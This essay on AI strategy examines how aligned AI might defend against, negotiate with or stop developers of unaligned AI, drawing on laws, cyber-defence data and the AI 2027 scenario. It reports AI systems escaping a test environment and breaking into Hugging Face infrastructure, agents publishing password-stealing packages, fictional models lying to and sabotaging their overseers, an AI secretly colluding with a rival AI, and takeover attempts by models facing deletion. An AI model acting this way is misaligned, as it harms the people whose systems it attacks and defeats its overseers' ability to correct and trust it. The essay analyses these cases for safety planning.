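The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to report serious incidents. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. In China, the national standards committee TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. The framework lists preventing loss of control among its principles and warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or manage, but it is guidance rather than law.

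The American and European laws seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But the laws mostly leave each company to decide what its framework contains, and none requires a particular alignment method.

They also miss some serious events. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research group LawAI, examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told European regulators. But the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the AI Act may not cover models that no one has put on the European market. The duty to report was clearer because a released model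 also took part. OpenAI apparently did not report an earlier incident, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. A thief could become a new holdout before any report is due. The reporting duty also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI expects that better algorithms will soon let developers build models more capable than today's best while staying below that limit.

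The revenue thresholds exclude another group of followers. According to CAISI, Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of New York's $500 million threshold, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate it would still be below the threshold in 2027. Yet it probably had the most capable open-weight model in June 2026, and investors valued it at $65 billion a month later.

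## Aligned AI as a defence against unaligned AI

If neither the market nor the law constrains a developer, other people's aligned AI might still contain whatever that developer builds. Some alignment researchers prefer the term "AI defense system" to Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", and their term leaves open what form the protection takes. The mildest form would let holdouts keep working but make everyone else very hard to attack.

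### How the defence would work

To defend against unaligned AI, aligned AI has to come first and be widely used. Suppose one developer has an aligned superintelligence a year before any holdout can build an unaligned one. During that year, companies and governments use millions of copies to repair the software that runs banks, power grids and data centres, protect supplies of food and medicine, and help officials recognise forged evidence and bribery. When a holdout's system appears, AI monitors look for stolen computing power and unexplained payments, and isolate the machines involved.

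A newly escaped AI would probably have far too few resources to overpower anyone. It would need more computing power, money, equipment and human helpers, and it could get them quickly only if others had left them within easy reach. Christiano mentions this "free energy" in passing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. For example, if an escaped AI had $1 million and doubled it every month through a kind of trading that nobody else was clever enough to do, it would have about $4 billion after a year. If thousands of aligned systems were already making the same trades, most of the profit would be gone. At a return of 2% a month, the escaped AI would have less than $1.3 million after the same year.

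Aligned systems can use up the profitable trades in this way, but not the opportunities for theft or blackmail. They have to remove those by protecting the potential victims, which is slower and earns less.

Defenders may get some practice before they face a very capable opponent. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online essay, argues that a model facing deletion might attempt a takeover that would probably fail, because it would otherwise be certain to lose. Other models might overestimate their chances, or want something short of a takeover. Failed attempts by weak systems would show people which defences need work, though a more patient system would give no such warning.

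### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even if aligned AI has most of the resources, an unaligned system might use its share better. Christiano considered this problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a game theory argument about symmetric games in which an extra move can never hurt a player. The second player in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then steal that strategy.

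Christiano's assumption is that for anything an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. He means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which people can later use for whatever they decide they want. If the assumption holds and people with aligned AI start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

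Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, objected in the comments that an AI that defers to its user also defers to the user's mistakes. An unaligned competitor can follow the best plan it finds, but an aligned AI may have to give up a plan that its user doesn't understand. Christiano replied that he imagined users asking for something more like money, and continued control over it, rather than giving narrow orders such as to start a car company. The AI would know as much as any unaligned system about which resources were worth having. But he shared a related worry, that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

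Wei Dai also suggested treating the assumption as a goal, since people would have to work to make it true. If that proved too hard, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or to get governments to coordinate.

An alignment tax could make the assumption false. Suppose the holdouts' resources triple every year, while everyone else's grow by only 50% because aligned systems are slower or more cautious. The defenders' advantage starts at 99 to 1 and halves every year, so the holdouts catch up in less than seven years. If the holdouts' resources double each year and everyone else's grow by 80%, catching up takes about 44 years. Defenders with a small tax therefore have much longer to improve their methods.

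The assumption is also about influence, and an AI could cause a catastrophe without coming close to winning the competition for it. An AI with 1% of the world's resources might never get 2%, yet still be able to release a disease that killed most people. Defenders gain nothing by copying that strategy, so they have to be able to stop it.

### What an attacker can do that a defender cannot

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks out-of-control AI would have several advantages over good AI. It could steal resources, manipulate people and institutions by lying, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also would not have to coordinate many different human actors. Byrnes wrote a separate essay on the problem later that year, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*

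Suppose a holdout's unaligned AI has copied itself onto a million computers in homes and offices. The defenders' AI may be able to break into those computers and delete the copies, but they belong to other people in dozens of countries, and doing so is usually a crime. The defenders would have to ask the owners, or persuade courts and governments to act. Meanwhile, the unaligned AI could keep copying itself without anyone's permission.

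More drastic measures need wider consent. A government might be able to stop the AI by shutting down the country's internet for a week, but this would also interrupt payments and hospital services. Officials would want strong evidence first, and the AI could spread false evidence to confuse them. Legislatures could approve emergency powers in advance, though they would then have to trust whoever held those powers not to abuse them.

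Caution also delays ordinary defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI security tools have no standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential. Attackers can use an unreliable tool because they can try again when it fails.

Defenders have advantages of their own. They can work openly, share what they learn and call the police. They can also give their AI direct access to the code it protects, which an outside attacker usually lacks. An escaped AI has to hide, which limits how fast it can buy equipment or recruit people.

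### How much more defence may cost than attack

The offence-defence balance determines whether the defenders' greater resources are enough. Let s be the holdouts' share of the world's resources, and let r be the number of units that defenders must spend to counter one unit of attack. If the defenders can spend everything they have, the defence holds as long as

r × s ≤ 1 − s

or, rearranged, r ≤ (1 − s) / s. If holdouts command 1% of resources and defenders 99%, defence fails once each unit of attack takes more than 99 units to counter. Defenders also have to feed and house people, so they cannot really spend everything. If they spend a tenth of their resources on defence, the limit falls to 9.9.

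| Holdouts' share of resources | Highest r if defenders spend everything | Highest r if defenders spend a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.4 |

Voluntary adoption of alignment methods therefore helps even when far from universal, because each new adopter moves resources from the attackers' side to the defenders'. If holdouts were at 20% and defenders devoted a tenth of their resources to defence, defence would have to take fewer resources than attack.

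The limit also falls if defenders must protect many things at once. Suppose there are twenty ways to cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the defenders divide their 99 units equally because they don't know which one the attacker will choose. The attacker puts its whole unit into one of the twenty. Defence now fails once r exceeds 4.95. Defenders can do better if they can move their resources quickly. They can reassign AI analysts within minutes, for example, but cannot move a reinforced power station.

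For some attacks, r may be far above these limits. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on malicious software patches, in which someone submits an apparent bug fix that secretly adds a new flaw. These attacks cost about a thousand times less than defending against them, and automated defences detect only about 62% of the attempts. If every kind of attack had this ratio, holdouts with 0.1% of the world's resources could defeat a defence that used all the rest.

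But reviewing patches takes an unusual amount of work because defenders have to examine every submission. Many other defences require work only once. When a programmer fixes a flaw, the fix protects every computer that installs it, however often attackers try to exploit the flaw. The work per attack therefore falls as the number of attacks rises. Defenders would do best to find such measures and put them in place before the attacks begin.

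### Cyber defence in 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from cyber defence, because people already use AI both to attack computers and to protect them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the software flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. This ability can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who finds a flaw first.

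A few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *The Defender's Window* that defenders have a head start but must use it quickly. He explained that OpenAI had been releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but other companies had since published open-weight models just a few months behind. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes the window as a limited period in which frontier AI can help secure critical systems before powerful offensive capabilities become widespread.

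The window needs to be at least as long as the time it takes to fix a flaw. With a lag of four months, like GLM-5.2's in cyber capabilities, anyone can find by May a flaw that the best models could first find in January. If the people responsible need six months to fix it and get the fix installed, their users are exposed for two months.

OpenAI has tried to shorten this time on its own systems. *The defender’s window is closing* describes an emergency effort in which more than 250 people and the company's latest cyber models searched over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI wrote all the patches, and the company had to withdraw only 0.53% of them. But OpenAI found in follow-up checks that some repairs had entered the code without reaching all the machines that needed them. OpenAI could order its own staff to prioritise these repairs, which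 nobody can do for most of the world's software.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and much of the world uses, is a harder test. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers early access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix flaws. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had released patches for 629.

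In a critical review, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, Garrity wrote in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German analysis, explains that the higher figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, and that only 217 of those are marked as fixed in the ledger. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

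Either total leaves most of the reported flaws without a patch. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to its dashboard as quoted on Openwall's security mailing list (2026). The patched share doubled in just over five months, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reported flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of this backlog is recent, since Anthropic added nearly two thirds of the ledger's entries after early September. The reports also vary in quality. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability.

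A growing backlog need not lead to more successful attacks. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, in good part because disclosures rose while the number exploited stayed the same. So AI helped the firms find many flaws before attackers used them, but did not yet make attacks rarer.

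In direct contests between AI agents, neither attackers nor defenders have a clear lead. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents got an initial foothold in 28.3%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, though so few contests cannot establish that the two sides are equal. The results suggest that the defenders' advantage depends on how strictly their success is defined, and a defence against an irreversible catastrophe would have to meet the stricter standard.

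AI-written patches may also leave defenders less secure than they think. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few patches did. The models often closed only some of the routes, or passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. OpenAI's fixes could have the same problem even though few were withdrawn, because a company may never notice that a patch is incomplete. Newer models may do better, especially when engineers who know the code check their work.

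Some defenders may have no access to the best tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that poorly funded organisations with old computer systems will face stronger attackers but be unable to adopt AI defences. A whole country could be in the same position if high prices or another state's export controls cut it off from frontier AI. Restricting a model to trusted defenders extends their head start over attackers, but it leaves organisations without access with flaws they cannot find. An escaped AI could use those organisations' computers to grow, even if it never got into a bank or an AI company.

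### Why biology may be harder to defend

Biological defence is harder to measure, since researchers cannot release a dangerous disease to test defences against it. It will probably take more time and effort than defending software. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people from a new disease usually means designing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine, then giving it to each person. In the COVID pandemic, almost eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had completed large trials.

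AI could shorten vaccine design considerably, though factories and clinics would still take time. If a vaccine takes 100 days and infections double every five days, there is time for twenty doublings, enough to turn 100 cases into about 100 million unless people slow the spread in other ways. An attacker could also release several diseases at once, in several cities.

Defenders can avoid some of this delay with measures that don't require knowing the disease in advance. Air filters and good masks work against many airborne infections, so people could install or stockpile them before an attack. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Lehane writes that OpenAI supports AB 1864, a California bill that would require gene-synthesis companies and manufacturers of small synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. But one supplier that skipped the checks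 could sell an attacker what the others had refused. Relying on screening would therefore mean dealing with holdouts in the gene-synthesis industry as well as in AI.

### When defence would end the acute risk period

Defence could end the danger for good if it kept working as attackers became more capable. Brockman hopes that AI will write much more secure code and prove mathematically that software has certain security properties. If such a proof is correct, even a more intelligent attacker cannot carry out the kinds of attack it rules out. The attacker could still bribe an employee or damage the hardware, which the proof does not cover. Defenders would need similarly lasting protection against every other route to an irreversible catastrophe, including disease. Once they had it, holdouts could build more powerful systems without bringing the danger back.

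Other defences work only as long as the defenders stay ahead. If safety depends on finding and repairing flaws before open-weight models can find them, defenders have to do this again with each new generation of AI. Aligned systems would have to keep most of the world's resources and improve at least as fast as the holdouts' systems. People would have to keep paying for monitors, vaccine factories and repairs, perhaps after decades in which nothing had gone wrong.

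A defence that needs constant upkeep can still end the acute risk period if the upkeep is dependable. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and people live there safely because their institutions have maintained the dikes and pumps for generations. But the remaining risk has to be very small. A constant 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe gives a 90% chance of avoiding one for a century, but only a 37% chance over a thousand years. Defenders would have to keep lowering the risk, or use the time to find protection that needs less upkeep.

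If attack remains much easier than defence on even one route to catastrophe, strong defences elsewhere do not compensate. A world with perfectly secure computers but no defence against engineered diseases would still be in the acute risk period. Its defenders would have to keep holdouts from building dangerous AI systems.

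## Using the first aligned systems to persuade, bargain with or stop other projects

If defence leaves even one route to catastrophe open, somebody has to change what the holdouts do. A developer with the first aligned superintelligence could use it to show holdouts how dangerous their systems are, to help negotiate an agreement, to offer a settlement from a position of strength, or to shut their projects down. Unlike persuasion, force doesn't need the holdouts' consent, but it takes far more power, which gives everyone else a reason to resist.

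### Demonstrating the danger

An aligned system could produce better evidence of danger than people have now. For example, it could train a model using a holdout's own methods and demonstrate that the model behaves well in tests but sabotages its developers once it believes nobody is watching. *The Checklist* (2024) gives the personal view of Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, on what Anthropic or a similar company has to accomplish. He recommends preparing to turn any clear sign of an emerging risk into a simple, rigorous demonstration, ideally one that people without technical training can follow.

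The demonstration has to convince only the holdout's leaders, or a government with authority over them. In the earlier example, the developer would adopt the $2 billion alignment method if it thought the method cut the chance of disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points. If a demonstration raised its estimate of that reduction from 1 percentage point to 2, the developer would adopt the method without any law or payment.

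Evidence does less to change the behavior of a developer that already believes in the danger but feels trapped in a race. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees are generally the most concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that the companies were still developing AI at full speed while asking for regulation or a global pause.

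Other projects would probably be easier to persuade after alignment is solved than they are in today's race. Adopting an alignment method that takes few extra resources is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Evidence can also win support for a rule that binds everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies petitioned Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

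Holdouts may also distrust evidence that comes from a competitor. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its own AI is misaligned, and the leading developer tells it that the AI is misaligned. The developer would certainly say this if it were true, but would also be 80% likely to say it if it were false, because it gains if its competitor stops. The government should therefore raise its estimate only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 35%. If the government instead runs its own test, which catches 90% of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones, a positive result should raise its estimate to about 89%.

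This only works if the government can trust its own test. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), American diplomats tell China that its leading AI is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then supply tests for China to run on its own computers, and the AI passes. The Americans suggest that the AI sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security in the same data centres, but the Chinese are not persuaded. By this time the AI has also had months to advise Chinese officials and win their confidence.

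Forethought, a research organisation, warns that people may find it difficult to tell real evidence from fake as AI-generated video, audio and text improve. A demonstration would therefore be most persuasive if the holdout's own experts could repeat it on computers that no advanced AI had controlled, before their government came to depend on the system under suspicion.

### Helping people negotiate

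An aligned system could also help developers and governments reach an agreement. It could search for terms that both sides prefer to a race, work out how each side might cheat, and design ways to detect it. *AI 2027* considers AI-powered lie detectors, which would let each country ask the other's officials whether they were breaking the agreement. It adds that politicians would be reluctant to let lie detection spread, because it would make lying harder for them.

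An AI might be most useful for making promises that people would believe. A country that expects to be ten times stronger than another in two years can promise not to exploit its advantage, but the weaker country can't hold it to that promise later. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, suggests that countries could trust an AI to enforce such a promise if its designers had trained it suitably. Both countries would have to trust the training, so they would probably need to design or inspect the AI together.

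Everyone able to block the agreement would still have to accept it, and AI may speed that up less than it speeds up AI research. Holden Karnofsky has described a hope that careful developers will use aligned AI of roughly human ability to study threats, improve alignment methods, and set and monitor standards, until they outnumber careless developers. One reader objected that AI might accelerate capabilities research much more than it accelerates coordination between people, or between AI systems that serve different people. Humanity would then get opportunities to make serious mistakes faster than it gained the wisdom to avoid them.

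Even if AI speeds up treaty negotiations, the negotiators can end up worse off if it speeds up a competitor's research more. Suppose that without AI a treaty takes 24 months to negotiate and a careless competitor is 12 months from a dangerous system. The negotiators need twice as much time as they have. If AI makes negotiation four times faster and the competitor's research ten times faster, the treaty takes six months but the competitor needs only 1.2, so the negotiators need five times as much time as they have.

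Another reader disputed that a lack of wisdom is the main cause of conflict, arguing that people fight because they think they are competing for a fixed amount of something, and that AI could help by creating more to share. The same reader pointed out that Europe's trade with Russia did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, and that close trade has not removed the risk of war over Taiwan. A settlement over AI could make every country far richer, which is a good reason to agree. But only one country can be the most powerful, and wealth will not satisfy a government that cares mainly about being first.

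In *AI 2027*, talks between the United States and China fail in December 2027. Both countries have worked on technical means of verifying an agreement, and their engineers think these would probably work. But neither government wants to look as though it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty, so they do nothing. Better inspection tools might have reduced the doubts about honesty, but not the reluctance to be seen giving in.

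### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

Seven months later in *AI 2027*, the two countries do reach an agreement. By then the United States has an aligned superintelligence and a growing lead. This happens in the "slowdown" ending, one of two that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, which describes in unusual detail what might happen between solving alignment and ending the danger. In the other ending, the race continues and AI takes over.

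The slowdown ending of "AI 2027" begins in October 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. Researchers have found signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against them, but the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside alignment researchers, establishes that Agent-4 has been lying about its research, and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Agent-4 sped up AI research 70-fold, but Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold, so OpenBrain loses its lead.

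The American government regains the lead by concentrating computing power. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies accept in return for concessions, including a place in the project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By January 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned successor, Safer-2, and by April a superintelligence, Safer-4.

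DeepCent suspects that its own AI has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It picks an alignment strategy that seems quick and likely to reduce performance only slightly. The strategy fails, but no one at DeepCent notices. DeepCent is therefore a holdout by mistake, because it believes it has aligned its system.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned, cares nothing for China, and wants to accumulate power and computing resources. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. To enforce the bargain, they will design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is upholding the treaty whatever orders it later receives. Both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only this AI. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most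 of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, anyone who wanted to break the treaty would first have to defeat the AI in their own country. DeepCent-2 tells China that this is an ordinary peace treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House.

### What the settlement depends on

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their assumptions about alignment optimistic. By April, AI has written most of the tests and safety arguments for Safer-4, and the human researchers cannot keep up. If Safer-4 had been misaligned too, two unaligned AIs would have divided the future between them. Even if Safer-4 really is aligned, the settlement depends on several other things going well.

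One is that a single American project can absorb its competitors within weeks. Without that merger, making OpenBrain's AI safe would have slowed the project enough for DeepCent to draw level or pull ahead. The government could force the merger partly because OpenBrain was so dominant, but by the start of 2026 it already looked doubtful that one company would have such a lead. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month. Companies that close to the lead would have more to lose from a merger, and the government would find it harder to decide which of them should run the merged project.

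The scenario's peaceful outcome also depends partly on luck, because it requires China not to go to war while it still can. In December 2027, China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Two months later, Safer-3 offers the President options that include a compromise, but he chooses to race for outright victory, hoping that China will not fight or that the two sides can still make a deal before a war turns nuclear.

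DeepCent-2 must also prefer a bargain to a fight. Suppose the weaker side has a 20% chance of winning everything in a fight, and fighting would destroy value equal to 5% of the total for each side. The weaker side should accept any share above 15%, and the stronger side should be willing to give up to 25%, so a deal is possible. But if the weaker side wrongly believes it has a 40% chance of winning, it will demand at least 35%, and there is no deal. The stronger side's advantage therefore helps secure a deal only if both sides roughly agree on how large it is. The calculation also assumes that each side wants something it can share. An AI that wanted to control a particular planet, or could not tolerate any rival, might fight even with poor odds.

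In the scenario, a deal ends the danger from DeepCent-2 without aligning it or shutting it down. The AI gets a permanent share of space in return for leaving the Earth alone, and people depend on Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. Chinese leaders have no real say in this, because their own AI has betrayed them. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to China, it would have bargained for Chinese interests and probably asked for much more on Earth.

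In the ending Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, pro-democracy protests break out in China in 2030. The AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress the protests, and drones assist in a bloodless coup. A world government follows, with United Nations branding but under obvious American control. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee that controls the American AI then gives up its power. They present the ending as a forecast and say they would not aim for it.

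### Enforcement against the unwilling

If a holdout refuses every offer, the leading developer or its government could use the aligned system to stop it by force. The system might break into the holdout's data centres, disable its chips or cut off its supplies. This would again be a pivotal act, though one carried out with a well-aligned AI. It would not require the holdout's consent, but it would require the agreement of the people in charge of the aligned system and, in practice, of any government strong enough to retaliate.

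*AI 2027* illustrates Christiano's objection that enough power to enforce a narrow policy would also be enough to dictate a new world order. In the scenario, the advantage that lets the American side secure a treaty in 2028 also helps it bring down the Chinese government in 2030. A Chinese leader who foresaw this would be right to treat the aligned superintelligence as a threat to the state, even if the Americans sincerely promised to use it only against unaligned AI.

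In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also considers ordinary policy work more likely to succeed than a pivotal act. He concedes that persuading governments to adopt strict enough policies would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Yudkowsky thinks that building an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act would very probably destroy the world. This argument for policy work is weaker if alignment is solved, because the AI is then much less likely to destroy the world, though a pivotal act would still threaten other states.

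The leading developer could try to reassure other states by building an AI that would enforce the narrow policy and refuse any order to go further. This might work, but before the AI became powerful enough to overrule them, other states would have to inspect it and believe that its owners could not retrain it. The developer would therefore still need their cooperation.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers the same problem for an AGI project run by the American government. She argues that the project needs a detailed plan for how, once it has built AGI first, it would use its advantage without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She thinks this may be impossible, and that if it is, the project should turn to diplomacy instead.

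### The harm of intending a pivotal act

Critch argues that a developer planning to stop other projects can do damage long before it has the power to do so. If a company's staff believed that they would one day have to destroy their competitors' computers, other companies would learn of it when people changed jobs. Those companies would fear for their property, and for their physical safety if the attack went wrong, and would hurry to get powerful AI first. The company planning the attack would also have to recruit people willing to violate property rights and national borders for the greater good. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he remarks that a chief executive would have to wonder whether one of these recruits might take a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

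Critch agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger from other projects, but rejects the conclusion that the first developer of safe AGI must stop them. A company is likely to develop surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and it could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch even thinks humanity should have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

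Critch calls his alternative a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices. The devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment apparently running a rogue AI. If one company built this system by itself, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies designed the devices and installed them in their own territories, no single institution would have to impose the system on the rest, and people could stop or correct it along the way. Critch does not predict that humanity will manage this, and acknowledges that it would have to solve "a ton of coordination problems".

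Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to allow it. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Other commenters argued that a system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a superhuman attacker could probably hack it. They also said that if the suspected AI was in another country, setting off a pulse there might look much like firing a missile, and that the detectors would sometimes be wrong.

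These objections do not refute Critch's argument about intentions. A system that many countries had agreed to would still alarm them less than one a company had built in secret. But a pulse would use just as much force against a country that had refused to join, and the agreement among the others would itself be international coordination, which an alignment method cannot supply.

Some defenders of pivotal acts reply that the act need not interfere with anyone else's project. One envisioned fast computer copies of human brains, like those in the Arbital example, working out how to build an AI that pursued what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The defender acknowledged that the plan depends on the developer having a long enough lead and finishing quickly, and on the final AI persuading the world to step back voluntarily, without deception or manipulation.

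The copies could do more thinking, but they would not stop a competitor from releasing an unaligned AI the following month. If persuasion failed, the developer would again have to choose between using force and relying on defences. The same defender now prefers international agreements banning dangerous technology to AI-enabled pivotal acts.

### Leaving coordination to trusted AI

People may choose badly between persuasion, bargaining and force, especially if they have only a few months to decide. Supporters of automated alignment research can reply that people won't have to choose. If trustworthy AI is better than people at strategy and diplomacy, it makes sense to postpone the coordination problem, as critics say this approach does, until such AI exists and then hand the problem over to it.

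*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position where they could take over the world if they chose to. They hand off decisions when the AI decides in practice, even if a person formally approves. By July 2028 in *AI 2027*, a human committee still has authority over Safer-4, but it has stopped objecting to the AI's proposals because it always ends up agreeing with them. At that point, the AI's goals are a better guide to future American policy than the committee's goals.

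An AI could deserve trust but still make decisions its users would regret. The draft compares it to an honest chief executive who always obeys the board but has a different attitude to risk. This difference could be very important in negotiations between nuclear powers, where a user might prefer a poor agreement to a 2% chance of war, while the AI might accept that chance in the hope of a better agreement. The AI Futures Project expects people in charge of AI to trust it too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down.

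Bowman's *Checklist* is a good example of a plan that defers the later problems. In the first of its three chapters, developers prepare. In the second, AI can do any job that a person can do remotely, and it helps to solve alignment for systems much smarter than people. In the third, those systems exist. Bowman lists no tasks for the third chapter and hopes there will be none, because the most important decisions should already have been made. He expects governments and other important organisations to be heavily involved by then. If Anthropic still has major decisions to make, he thinks its main aim should be to help place them with institutions that have the legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

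Bowman wants Anthropic's safety policy to pass what he calls the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears about AGI. The policy passes if another company could adopt it, put someone with such views in charge of implementing it, and still behave safely, or at least fail visibly. Such a policy would guard against companies that adopted it half-heartedly, but it would do nothing about a company that refused to adopt it. In the plan's second chapter, Bowman would also use AI to improve forecasting and help people reach consensus.

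A commenter on Bowman's *The Checklist* asked for "a clear exit plan", with an argument that it would leave the world in an acceptable situation. The commenter read Bowman as proposing that Anthropic solve alignment perfectly and then hand everything to the government, and worried that the government would build vastly superhuman AI as fast as possible. The objection applies even if the alignment work succeeds. A government with a perfect alignment method and a foreign competitor a few months behind would still have to decide whether to race, negotiate or attack, and Bowman's plan does not specify which.

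The commenter's own exit plan also relies on handoff, but to less capable AI. Developers would build AI just capable enough to replace top human experts, and trustworthy enough to be left with questions whose answers people cannot check. They would then try to go at least three years without needing anything much smarter. To gain those years, they would use huge amounts of AI labour to make agreements easier to reach and enforce, for example by tracking data centres from satellites and finding rewards and penalties for other countries.

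### Whether handoff answers the deferral claim

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that trusted AI systems would have to keep their successors aligned and also handle "exogenous risk", meaning danger from outside the project, including other developers' unaligned AI. The post mentions several ways they could do this: publishing alignment methods and encouraging others to use them, staying ahead of rival projects, defending against particular attacks, pushing for new policies, and coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them.

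Aligned AI systems could try to persuade, bargain with or stop other projects, but so could people. Handoff therefore does not remove the coordination problem, and at first only changes who works on it. To answer the deferral claim, supporters of handoff have to show that AI would succeed where people would fail.

If the first systems are trustworthy and capable enough, Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that they manage the risks above 90%, even with a lead of only about a month. This estimate is a judgment, not a calculation, and it depends on the systems gaining time as they go. Suppose they start with a four-week lead, and making each new generation safe takes three weeks. If they regain three weeks per generation by delaying competitors or helping them work more safely, they can continue indefinitely. If they regain only two, the lead is gone after four generations.

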